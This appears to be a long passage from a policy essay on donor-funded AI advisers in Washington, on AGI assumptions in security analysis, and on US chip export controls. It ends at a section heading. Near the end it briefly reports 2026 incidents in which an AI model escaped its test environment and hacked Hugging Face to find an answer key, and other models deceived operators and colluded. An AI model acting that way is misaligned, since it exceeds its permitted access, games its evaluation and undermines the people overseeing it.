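A donor can still decide which subjects get specialists. Open Philanthropy paid for fellows in AI and biosecurity because it was already worried about both, and nobody offered the same senators a free expert on housing. An office with a full-time AI specialist paid for by someone else will probably do more about AI than it otherwise would. Fellows' career prospects may also give a donor influence, because a fellowship lasts only a year or two and a fellow who wants to stay in AI policy knows that one foundation funds many of the likely employers. The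 Washington Examiner gives no example of fellows changing their advice for that reason, and it notes that some have published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI.

Zwetsloot planned for Open Philanthropy to be one funder among several. Horizon's other early donors included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation, and millions more have come through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on gifts from wealthy people in the technology industry. But in 2023, Good Ventures alone gave Horizon $11.8 million, more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit. Horizon's staff have reason to care about the views of a donor that large, even if it never gives them instructions.

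The fellowships became a public controversy in October 2023, when Politico reported on the fellows in Congress. At the time, Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young were helping Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, run an inquiry into how to regulate AI. Politico found that each of the three had a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy who worked on AI or a closely related issue (Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). So did Richard Blumenthal, a senior member of the Judiciary Committee, where a plan to license AI had recently originated. Blumenthal's fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and on the House and Senate committees that deal with science and commerce.

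Open Philanthropy published the name and host of every fellow in the first class when the placements began, so Lazzaro went too far in calling this influence covert, at least for that class. The list included Heinrich's fellow and noted that he would support the senator's technology and energy work and the Senate AI Caucus, but outsiders could not see the advice he gave.

Politico's findings are good evidence that the fellows had access to influential lawmakers. Four senators with unusual influence over AI law had a fellow from one small programme. This is unlikely to be chance, since fellows who want to work on AI will seek out the offices that handle it. The findings are much weaker evidence that the fellows changed anyone's mind. Senators who already cared about AI had the most reason to want a specialist, so their later interest may have had nothing to do with the fellow. Testing whether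 the fellows changed senators' views would require comparing these offices with others that wanted a fellow but did not get one.

### Secondment from a university

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA) lets universities and nonprofits lend staff to federal agencies that struggle to hire people with the skills they need. The lender usually keeps paying the person's salary and benefits, and the agency reimburses all, some or none of this, depending on the secondment.

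A freedom-of-information request made the paperwork public in one case, reported in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, held several senior posts in the Biden White House between March 2021 and June 2022. While there, he used the IPA to hire Ben Buchanan, who directed CSET's CyberAI project, to help with AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university each month.

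Because of the reimbursements, taxpayers rather than Moskovitz paid Buchanan's salary while he was a White House adviser, even though Open Philanthropy supplied almost all of CSET's funding at the time. This differs from the Horizon fellowship, where donors pay the fellows' salaries. Open Philanthropy's role came earlier, when it funded the growth of the centre from which Matheny recruited Buchanan.

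Buchanan probably got the appointment more because Matheny knew him than because of money. Matheny had run the centre where Buchanan worked and presumably knew what to expect from him. Altair, the alignment researcher, likewise found it much easier to take on someone he already knew, and officials of every persuasion have the same habit. A donor who pays for a think tank is therefore also paying for a pool of people whom its former leaders may later bring into government.

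Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had taken leave from his professorship and followed the law and ethics rules. He said that while in government he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff", and that both Biden and Trump had used the IPA to hire AI experts. His reply is a good answer to the suggestion that he took orders from a donor. It does not address whether the White House should have searched more widely for its expert, which is a question about Matheny's choice more than Buchanan's conduct.

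The Washington Examiner emphasizes that Buchanan worked on restricting chip exports to China, a policy also supported by Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models. The letter it cites dates from 2025, when Anthropic urged the new Trump administration to keep existing controls. Anthropic's later support for the controls is poor evidence that the people who designed them were working for the company.

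In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote a series of letters to federal agencies about the Biden administration's use of the IPA to recruit AI staff. He wrote of "reasonable concerns" that these fellows were "shaping federal policy to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people". He named Moskovitz and claimed that large AI companies were using the arrangement to pursue an anti-competitive agenda from inside the government.

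Cruz conflated the donors who support AI safety with the companies that build AI, though the two groups have different interests. Moskovitz belongs to both, as a donor who has also invested in Anthropic, but most large AI companies did not help pay for these staff. Cruz's argument also fits fellowships better than it fits Buchanan, whose salary the government reimbursed. Cruz and Horizon's supporters agree on the need for outside expertise. Founders Pledge quotes his remark that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI as a reason to fund Horizon.

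### Funded think tanks

Think-tank researchers don't report to government officials. Their director hires them, and donors or clients pay for their work. A funder therefore has more room to influence the work than on the other routes into government. It can choose which institutions exist, pay for some research questions and not others, and decline to renew a grant. The government's protection is that policymakers can ignore the research.

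CSET is the largest example. Open Philanthropy gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021, according to the Washington Examiner, enough for about 500 fellowships at the 2022 price. If Open Philanthropy had stopped funding it, CSET would have had to replace nearly its whole budget, whereas a think tank with many funders can lose one and keep operating.

CSET, which the grant funded, also supplied people to the other routes into government. Matheny and Buchanan went from CSET to the White House. Zwetsloot and Horizon's senior director for programmes had both worked at CSET, which also hosted one of the 2022 fellows, so Open Philanthropy was funding both the fellow and the host. This overlap is roughly what one would expect when a single donor has decided to build up a small field, as was the case in 2019, though a critic could call it a closed circle.

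Matheny now runs the RAND Corporation, a much older and larger think tank that does most of its work for government clients. RAND has also received Open Philanthropy grants and hosted Horizon fellows. RAND's survival depends less on a single donor than CSET's does, though one donor can matter a great deal to a single team's research. According to the Washington Examiner, Matheny told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and a forthcoming White House action on AI.

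He also once sat on Horizon's advisory board and was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints members of the company's board. He left the trust because of a potential appearance of conflict of interest, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. His departure suggests he thought the overlap would look bad, which gives some support to critics who thought the same.

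Several new think tanks opened in Washington in 2023, including the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Matsakis traced the institute's money to Rethink Priorities, a think tank with links to effective altruism. Rethink Priorities had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy the year before to study AI governance. An official who looked up the institute's immediate funder would not have seen Moskovitz's name.

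Two of the other newcomers had no known money from him. Eric Gastfriend, an entrepreneur, said he was paying for Americans for Responsible Innovation himself. Daniel Colson's Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute relied at first on anonymous donors from technology and finance, and had already met two dozen lawmakers. But both men came from effective altruism. Gastfriend had co-founded a student group at Harvard, and Colson had helped lead an effort to start such groups at every college, though he later tried to distance himself from the movement. Matsakis placed Colson's institute in the same broad ideological tradition as the group that Open Philanthropy's money had reached. Both men had this background before their groups were funded, so a single donor cannot explain all the agreement among these groups.

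### The conflict-of-interest charge

Critics argue that a donor with a stake in an AI company should not pay for the people who help write AI rules. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Washington Examiner that the AI industry was placing its own staff in Congress, where they might write AI laws, and called this a conflict of interest.

Such a donor could benefit in two ways. Under a licensing system, companies would need permission to build or sell powerful models. Large firms can afford the lawyers and safety tests a licence would require, but start-ups may not be able to, so licensing could protect established companies from competition. A focus on distant risks could also take up Congress's time. Critics cited by Politico feared that lawmakers busy with future catastrophes would neglect rules on the products companies already sell. Economists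 call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own ends.

An official has a conflict of interest when something she stands to gain could sway her from her public duty, even if it doesn't. Moskovitz has held no public office, and a Horizon fellow need not own shares in an AI company, so the charge depends on a link between Moskovitz's financial interest, past or present, and the fellow's public duties. For example, a fellow might hope for a later job at an organisation that Moskovitz funds. That link is plausible but weaker than the one between an official and her own investments.

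Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021, at about the time Matheny and Buchanan entered the White House. By 2025 his stake had reportedly grown to roughly $500 million. He and Tuna moved it to a nonprofit early that year so that they would not profit personally from selling the shares, according to a New York Times article that Jacobine (2026) quotes in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. The stake would now be worth billions. Moskovitz had also been a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board.

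The transfer answers only part of the charge. Moskovitz still owned the shares when Buchanan went to the White House and when Politico found the fellows in the Senate. Since 2025 the nonprofit, rather than Moskovitz personally, has stood to gain from the shares. If it funds AI policy work, that work will have more money when Anthropic does well. Outsiders cannot check whether it does, because the couple's spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

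This kind of dependence may soon spread well beyond one couple. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, projects that new AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, sees a problem with the source of that money. Her example is Redwood Research, a nonprofit backed by a $36 million grant that includes support from Coefficient Giving. OpenAI brought it in to investigate how OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. If the next round of such grants comes from people who hold shares in AI companies, the budget for outside scrutiny of those companies will rise and fall with their share prices.

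Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reported that the valuation could send billions of dollars to philanthropy. On the day of the listing, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruism is now too closely tied to AI companies and too willing to let AI take charge of the future. He wants "humanists" to take the lead. Jacobin makes a related complaint that the money mostly circulates within a self-selecting community that has grown up around the technology industry.

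Williams and Cruz both object to ties between effective altruists and AI companies, but they fear opposite results. Cruz expects heavy regulation that suits the largest firms. Williams expects too little restraint, because people with friends, jobs and money in the industry will not try to stop it. Evidence for one theory therefore doesn't necessarily support the other. Funded advisers have in some cases pushed for strict rules that Anthropic dislikes, which weakens both theories.

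The day before Anthropic's listing, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that has received Open Philanthropy money, led a public statement accusing the company of taking severe risks. More than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, have signed it, according to the centre's own newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Moskovitz told the New York Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. An investor who wanted the highest possible price would be unlikely to say so in the week of the sale. However, making such statements takes little commitment, and Anthropic still raised more than $81 billion in the listing.

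An argument over an actual bill is better evidence. In October 2026 somebody leaked Anthropic's draft of a federal AI law that would have overridden many state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, found it stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress. He thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because of the state laws it would have displaced. Mowshowitz is a blogger who has long warned about AI risk, and he objected to a provision that would have spared companies from dealing with many separate state regimes. On that provision, at least, Anthropic's commercial interest diverged from the views of someone in the safety community. AI companies also disagree among themselves. Anthropic has argued for chip export controls, while OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that American firms are not short of chips.

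Defenders also say that donors usually support people who already agree with them. The Washington Examiner accepts this point in its own exposé, and the timing supports it. Open Philanthropy was funding AI safety work before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, according to Transformer, which Coefficient Giving funds. Moskovitz had acted on his concern about AI safety years before he bought Anthropic shares, so the shares cannot have caused it. They might still have led him to favour particular policies, though his call for a slowdown makes that less likely.

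Even if this defence is right, the funding still gives donors influence. A donor who picks out people who agree with him and pays for their training, salaries and research can change the mix of opinions in Washington without changing anyone's mind. Experts with equally sincere views but no patron will be absent from the discussion. As the Washington Examiner notes, this gives wealthy donors' preferences more of a presence in policy debates. Whether it also distorts the advice depends on whether the views it favours are better or worse supported than the ones it crowds out.

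### Other interests that pay for advisers

These routes are not unique to effective altruists. Joseph Keller, a 2022 Open Philanthropy fellow, had earlier held a science policy fellowship from the American Association for the Advancement of Science at a federal agency. TechCongress, a separate programme, placed its sixteenth group of 15 technologists in House and Senate offices in 2026 to advise on subjects including AI and export controls, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*.

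Companies mostly use lobbyists. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million on lobbying the federal government in 2022, 5 per cent more than the year before, according to Lazzaro. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year. Defenders of the fellowships can fairly say that they are small beside this, though the comparison is inexact because the companies' figure covers every issue they lobbied on, from taxes to antitrust, and leaves out what they gave to think tanks. Coefficient Giving's $490 million for long-term and existential risk in 2025 is about seven times the companies' lobbying total, but much of it went to work unconnected with federal policy. Which side spends more on influencing AI policy depends on which research grants count as influence.

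Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, is the closest parallel to Moskovitz. His philanthropic initiative, Schmidt Futures, indirectly paid the salary of an official at the White House science office who later became its chief of staff. It had a similar arrangement for other staff, and the office's lawyers urged one employee to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) takes these details from Politico's reporting. Winters wrote it for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which campaigns for tighter rules on AI and so takes a side in the dispute.

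Schmidt also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress relied on for advice about AI and defence. Executives from Google, Oracle and Amazon were also members. The commission urged the government to spend far more on AI research and deployment, and announced in 2021 that its work had inspired hundreds of bills. At the time, Schmidt held investments in several AI companies, including Rebellion Defense, which sells AI to the military. The commission opened its meetings and records to the public only after Winters's organisation sued and a court ordered it to.

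Schmidt's conflict of interest was more direct than Moskovitz's, because Schmidt himself held both the public role and the investments. Defenders of Horizon who cite Schmidt have a good answer to anyone who thinks effective altruists invented the practice, but not to a critic like Stretton, who could object to both cases.

In September 2026 the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of trying to strong-arm the military. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes such attacks as a way for opponents of regulation to discredit wider public anxiety about AI. A Politico poll found that 63 per cent of Americans think AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, so the fear is not confined to people funded by Moskovitz.

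## How assumptions about advanced AI shape security analysis

Officials usually look first at the recommendation in a think-tank paper or a fellow's memo, but that recommendation depends on the writer's earlier choices of problem, time horizon, probabilities, worst case, costs and policies to compare. Beliefs about AI can affect each of these choices. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) warn that debates about AI often rest on "hidden assumptions". Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman used to build AI systems for the government.

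### The problem and the deadline

The RAND Corporation has a Center for the Geopolitics of AGI. Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* gives two reasons for studying the subject. AI may soon match or exceed people in nearly every domain that matters to economies and armies, and even if it doesn't, increasingly advanced AI will continue to transform both. The second reason supports studying AI but not AGI in particular. The center's focus on AGI determines what its staff work on. According to RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, one of their questions is what safeguards, if any, could constrain a superintelligent system. An analyst who expected AI to level off soon would have little reason to study that question.

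*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) takes a race as its subject, while Sullivan and Feldman leave open whether China is racing at all, since it may prefer to wait and copy American breakthroughs cheaply. The contributors to the race volume include James Fearon, a political scientist known for his work on why states go to war, so interest in AGI extends beyond people trained in AI safety. But Joel Predd of RAND helped edit the series, so the volume is not independent evidence that RAND chose the right problem.

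Some analysts state their time horizon openly. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) assumes that AI progress will continue at its current pace or speed up. It then describes four phases of competition, none of which is a long stall: both the United States and China pursue AGI, one nearly has it, one has it, and both have it.

A policy plan can also conflict with its author's own forecast of when powerful AI will arrive. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants governments to start with transparency laws and use what they learn to write stricter rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* argues that this leaves no time for the stricter rules, because Amodei himself expects powerful AI within a year or two.

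### Putting a number on it

In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), delivered at the National War College while he was still in office, Sullivan said that some experts expected exponential growth well within the decade, while others thought AI had reached a plateau or soon would. He concluded that the government had to prepare for the full range of possibilities. In an August 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, he said that policy should treat transformative AI in the next couple of years as a "distinct possibility", though not a certainty.

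Even if officials prepare for every scenario, deciding how much to spend requires an expected-value calculation, and someone has to estimate the probabilities that go into it.

Two analysts, one worried and one sceptical, might assess a measure that costs $50 billion. Both think it would cut by a fifth the chance that a rival gains lasting dominance through AI, and both value the resulting loss at $5 trillion. The worried analyst puts the chance at 10 per cent, so she recommends the measure because it removes two percentage points of risk, worth $100 billion. The sceptic puts the chance at 1 per cent, so he advises against the measure because it removes only 0.2 percentage points, worth $10 billion. The measure would break even if the chance were 5 per cent.

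Neither analyst counts people not yet born. Their advice depends on their beliefs about AI and the rival, so a critic would be wrong to blame longtermist ethics for the worried analyst's advice. Longtermism could still change the sceptic's mind. At a 1 per cent chance, the measure pays for itself if the loss is worth at least $25 trillion, and someone who counts many future generations might well value it that highly. An official can find out whether an adviser's recommendation depends on the probability or the valuation by asking for each separately.

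The time horizon also matters. If the loss would come in twenty years and the analysts discount at 7 per cent a year, the benefit that the worried analyst estimates falls to about $26 billion. She would then have to reject the measure too, even though her view of the danger has not changed.

### Which worst case?

In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, a Foreign Affairs essay, RAND researchers Chorev and Predd (2025) note that the 11 September 2001 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each upset an administration's plans. Officials could foresee many of the trends behind these events but mostly did not plan for the most challenging forms those trends might take. Chorev and Predd expect AI to bring even greater disruption, possibly during the current presidential term. They want Washington to prepare for the trade-offs now and find practical steps that would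 reduce risks and make the country more competitive.

The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its argument supports. The paper argues that nobody can be certain how AI will develop, and that officials should plan regardless of whether they are "bullish or bearish" about it. That is reasonable for contingency plans, which are cheap enough to be worth having at a probability of 1 per cent, but the $50 billion measure would need a higher probability to justify it.

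Advice to prepare for the worst can support opposite policies, because officials may disagree about what the worst is. An official who most fears a Chinese lead in AI has a reason to speed up American development, while one who most fears an AI that nobody can control has a reason to slow it down.

Sullivan sorts AI's risks and opportunities into four categories: security, economics, society and existential questions. Security includes cyber and biological attacks by non-state groups, along with "wonder weapons" in a rival's hands. Economics includes lost jobs and the concentration of wealth, and society includes misinformation and alienation. In each category he looks for steps the government could take to reduce the risks or expand the opportunities, and if there are none, he would not act. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the existential questions were "too imponderable at the moment"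 and that he concentrated on the other three. But he did not dismiss them, and had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years, sent it to many people and asked technologists how plausible it was. He thought working through the nearer problems would better prepare the government to handle the extreme ones.

Sullivan's interviewer, Nathan Labenz, replied that this depends on having enough time. If one company sets off runaway progress in two or three years, officials will not have finished practising on the easier problems. Another weakness of Sullivan's approach is that the existential category drops off the agenda because he has no answers to it, even though he has not judged it improbable. According to Labenz, Sullivan urged people in AI safety after the recording to describe their worst scenarios in concrete detail, so that officials would have clear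 threats to consider and plans for dealing with them.

### What counts as a cost

Labenz and Sullivan also discussed plans to build large American data centres in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Sullivan's main worries were that chips might leak to China, that security might be poor, and that the United States might come to depend on the Gulf for computing power as it once did for oil. Labenz added the risk that somebody might start runaway self-improvement outside American jurisdiction, which matters only if superintelligence is close. This did not change the conclusion, because Sullivan already wanted the most advanced training to happen in the United States.

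Delay can also carry risks. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) quotes this line as an example of the administration's preference for speed. The Pentagon's statement compares two risks without giving a probability or size for either. The Pentagon evidently shares the belief that AI will matter enormously in war, but its conclusion is nearly the opposite of the one most AI safety researchers would draw.

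Other costs depend on how the rival reacts, and an analyst who leaves out the reaction is in effect assuming that these costs are zero. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* raises the possibility that Chinese leaders would attack an American superintelligence project, believing that a limited strike could disrupt it without starting a full nuclear war. If the $50 billion measure raised the probability of a war costing $10 trillion by half a percentage point, that would wipe out the worried analyst's entire surplus.

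### Choosing an instrument

Sullivan and Feldman want policymakers to state their assumptions before arguing about policy. They ask whether AI will progress to superintelligence or level off for a long period, whether breakthroughs will be easy to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier. Two possible answers to each question give eight possible worlds.

Sullivan and Feldman think the United States might have to consider a second Manhattan Project if superintelligence is achievable and hard to copy, and China is racing. It would also tighten export controls as far as it could enforce them and perhaps seek an agreement with China on mutual restraint. If AI levels off and is easy to copy, but China is still racing, secrecy achieves little, so the better policy may be to release safe models openly or license them widely. Export controls could do harm in that case. Sullivan and Feldman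 advise officials to pick the scenario they think most likely, test each proposal against it, and then hedge against the most dangerous scenarios.

This makes many disagreements easier to locate, but an official still has to decide how likely each world is. All eight worlds also share the objective of extending American advantages over China while managing AI's risks, and the chart has no place to record doubts about that objective.

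People who believe in superintelligence can still favor very different policies. Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of *AI 2027*, thinks humans are more likely than not to lose control under present race conditions. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he wants a verified deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until about 2040. His proposal differs greatly from a Manhattan Project, though both assume that superintelligence is possible and would be decisive.

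### What security professionals believe

The best evidence on whether these assumptions are common outside AI safety comes from the AI Risk Barometer, a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues collected 111 complete responses between 30 April and 15 July 2026. About 87 per cent of respondents were current or former US government staff, with a median of ten years' service. They included retired generals, senior diplomats and intelligence leaders. Forty-seven per cent had experience in the Pentagon, 36 per cent in the State Department and 33 per cent in the Executive Office of the President.

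The survey had more than 70 questions. Respondents ranked threats, estimated the probability of particular disasters, said which military uses they would forbid, and gave early, middle and late dates for future AI systems.

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| AGI-like systems | 63 per cent expect them by 2032, 80 per cent by 2035 |
| AI operating outside human control within ten years | Median estimate 33 per cent; the middle half ranged from 15 to 75 per cent |
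| Global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 | One in four respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more |
| Threats most often ranked in the top three | Misuse by adversaries (72 per cent), automated disinformation (51 per cent) |
| Risk of escalation between the US and China | 54 per cent think AI will increase it |
| Decisions to use nuclear weapons | 96 per cent say a human must make them |

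About 87 per cent of respondents put the chance of loss of control within ten years at one in ten or higher, while only a quarter put the chance of a global catastrophe that high, even over a longer period. But of those who answered both questions, 61 per cent put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept.

The sample limits what anyone can infer from these figures. The institute recruited people through its professional networks and asked them to suggest others. It sent 350 invitations and offered $150 for a completed survey. More than 93 per cent of participants had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Officials who think AI is overrated had less reason to spend up to 50 minutes on the questions. If all the invitees who didn't take part had put the chance of loss of control below 10 per cent, the share putting it at 10 per cent or higher would fall from 87 per cent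 to about 28 per cent. In their foreword, the retired general Jack Shanahan and the institute's head, Philip Reiner, suggest that the sample size guarded against bias, but a larger sample recruited in the same way would lean in the same direction.

The survey's funding is another reason to treat its results with caution. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey and was a partner in the project. In October 2025 it had published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. A sponsor with that position has an interest in showing that security professionals are worried. The Institute for Security and Technology says its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and its researchers disclosed the funding and the recruitment method.

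People outside the longtermist community share some of these assumptions, though nobody knows how common they are among security professionals. Most of the respondents have government careers, and the military press has published even stronger claims. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, describes AGI as the ultimate asymmetric weapon, beyond even nuclear precedents. Some of the agreement may still have come from the AI safety community, because the respondents' predicted dates are close to those of professional forecasters, and scenarios such as *AI 2027* circulate widely in Washington.

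### Do these abstractions hide politics?

AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy group, thinks this style of analysis favours some political choices over others. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but reject AGI as the organising idea. They argue that once planners assume AGI is coming, the debate turns to how to align it, and citizens no longer get to ask what kinds of AI they want, who should build them and under what constraints.

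Loi and colleagues also object to how probabilities are used. An estimate of the probability of AGI by 2030 usually combines experts' personal judgements, but it is used in calculations as if it were a frequency observed over repeated trials. Disasters that are easy to model then draw attention away from others. For example, human rights violations could weaken democracy and leave countries unable to cooperate, which would prevent them from dealing with a later threat to civilisation. Loi and colleagues consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, but say that longtermists give it far less attention.

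Their third complaint is that putting extinction prevention first has political consequences, even though it looks neutral because almost everyone favours that goal. Dignity and justice are hard to convert into expected lives saved, so analysts can leave them out. If the $50 billion measure required companies to monitor their foreign-born engineers, for example, neither of the two imaginary analysts would count the loss of privacy or the discrimination, and they could debate whether the risk was 1 or 10 per cent without discussing either harm.

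That is a good criticism of cost-benefit analysis in general, but a weaker one of longtermism. Loi and colleagues object to calculations that multiply small probabilities by almost infinite future generations. The analysts' calculation does not include future generations, and Sullivan's categories do not depend on them either. Subjective probabilities are also hard to avoid in security policy, because events such as an invasion of Taiwan do not happen often enough to measure their frequency. Analysts can at least publish their ranges and show where the recommendation would change, as with the 5 per cent threshold above. The charge of determinism applies better to the CNAS phases than to Sullivan and Feldman, who say that government decisions help determine which future occurs.

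Later events have also made part of the paper outdated. In September 2025, Loi and colleagues described AI disasters as "imagined catastrophes", but in July and August 2026 several incidents came to light in which AI models broke out of their limits and acted against real systems. In one, an OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to escape its test environment and hack Hugging Face in search of an answer key. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say the incidents showed that AI could hack from start to finish on its own, deceive human operators and collude in secret. Their survey closed on 15 July, before OpenAI published its account of the breach, so the high estimates for loss of control were not a reaction to that disclosure.

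Loss of control on this scale is no longer speculative. A global catastrophe would require much more, including an AI that could resist organised efforts to stop it. Kokotajlo expects later systems with longer-term goals to fail far more ambitiously. This is still an extrapolation, but the evidence for it is firmer than it was a year earlier. The incidents have little bearing on whether China would gain lasting dominance from AI, so neither imaginary analyst has much reason to change that estimate. The incidents also support AlgorithmWatch's demand for accountability. After the disclosures, a House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing and a group of state attorneys general told it to preserve its records.

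### Institutions as the bottleneck

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they dispute how fast the effects will follow, because they think the speed will depend more on how slowly people and organisations change than on progress in the technology. Many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics expect superintelligence to overcome such obstacles. People who want to preserve existing professions and rules recognise the obstacles but tend to make the opposite mistake of treating them as fixed.

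Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so they think analysis should start with the trials and ask whether regulators could make testing faster without making it less safe. They apply a similar argument to AI research. Models have improved rapidly on tasks with easily checked answers, but expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote on open-ended research questions. For security, Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of defences, with more attention to resilience, which means society's ability to withstand attacks and failures.

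Two of the three, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, had made an earlier version of the case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compared AI to electricity and the internet. One 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, attributes that essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true, an explanation that, even if correct, doesn't rebut the essay's argument.

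On this view, a third analyst could expect rapid progress in AI and still put the chance of lasting dominance at 1 per cent, because the rival's army, ministries and factories would need years to put new models to use and other countries could catch up in the meantime. Security officials have seen such delays. Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that the United States led in frontier AI but was behind in adopting it for national security. Respondents to the Barometer likewise blamed slow adoption more on workforce skills, data systems and slow procurement than on the technology. But slow adoption can also increase the danger. Sullivan worried that China's military might adopt AI faster than the Pentagon, which could give China the advantage even if its models were weaker.

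The more serious reply is that institutions slow only the uses that need their cooperation. A regulator can keep an AI-designed drug off the market until trials finish, but Hugging Face had no such opportunity to refuse. Kapoor and colleagues would answer that this is why resilience matters, but resilience depends on institutions too. In the Barometer, 59 per cent of respondents named speed of response as a shortfall in defending against AI threats. An attacker with a capable model may not have to wait for anyone, while defenders still have to buy software, train staff and get approval.

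Even so, the two camps agree on many policies. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) predicts that AI will keep failing at some routine tasks until at least 2029. It still calls for governments to keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own, require transparency and independent audits from developers, and prevent unmonitored self-improvement. An official could support all of these policies while giving both camps equal credence.

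## Chip export controls on China and the advisers behind them

On 7 October 2022 the US government cut China off from the chips most useful for training advanced AI, and from much of the machinery for making them. The socialist magazine Jacobin has presented these export controls as the work of longtermists. Readers can test this claim by comparing the rule with the advice that several people who worked on the policy had already published.

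### What the controls restrict

Under an export control, a seller needs a government licence to ship a product abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set out the October rule in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which requires a licence to send China powerful AI chips, computers that contain them, and equipment for advanced chip factories. The bureau presumes it will refuse most applications for the chips. Americans also need a licence to help Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if nothing they supply comes from the United States.

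*Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the policy as targeting four choke points in the supply chain where American firms dominate: AI chips, chip design software, chipmaking equipment, and the components of that equipment. Each restriction closes a way around another. If the United States had blocked only the chips, Chinese firms would have had more customers for their own designs. The government therefore also invoked its foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods that foreigners make with American technology, so a Taiwanese factory that uses American tools cannot make a restricted chip for a Chinese designer.

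According to CSIS, the rule covered a chip only if it could perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. The second condition exempted the chips in video game consoles, which work alone. It also let Nvidia sell Chinese customers a version of its AI chip with slower connections. In 2023 the government adopted a test based on performance density, which measures computing power against the size of the chip. Ben Buchanan, the CSET researcher who became a White House adviser, said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that with hindsight he would have used that test from the start.

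The equipment controls for logic chips, which do calculations, apply to production at about 16 nanometres or below, a label for a generation of technology in which smaller numbers are more advanced. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had only just reached 14 nanometres, eight years after Intel. On 2 December 2024 the Commerce Department added 140 companies to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American goods. It also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, as Allen and Goldston recount in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (2025). President Trump has since loosened part of the policy by saying he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, according to MeriTalk's *Witnesses Warn Congress Against AI Chip Sales to China*.

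### Why compute gives a government leverage

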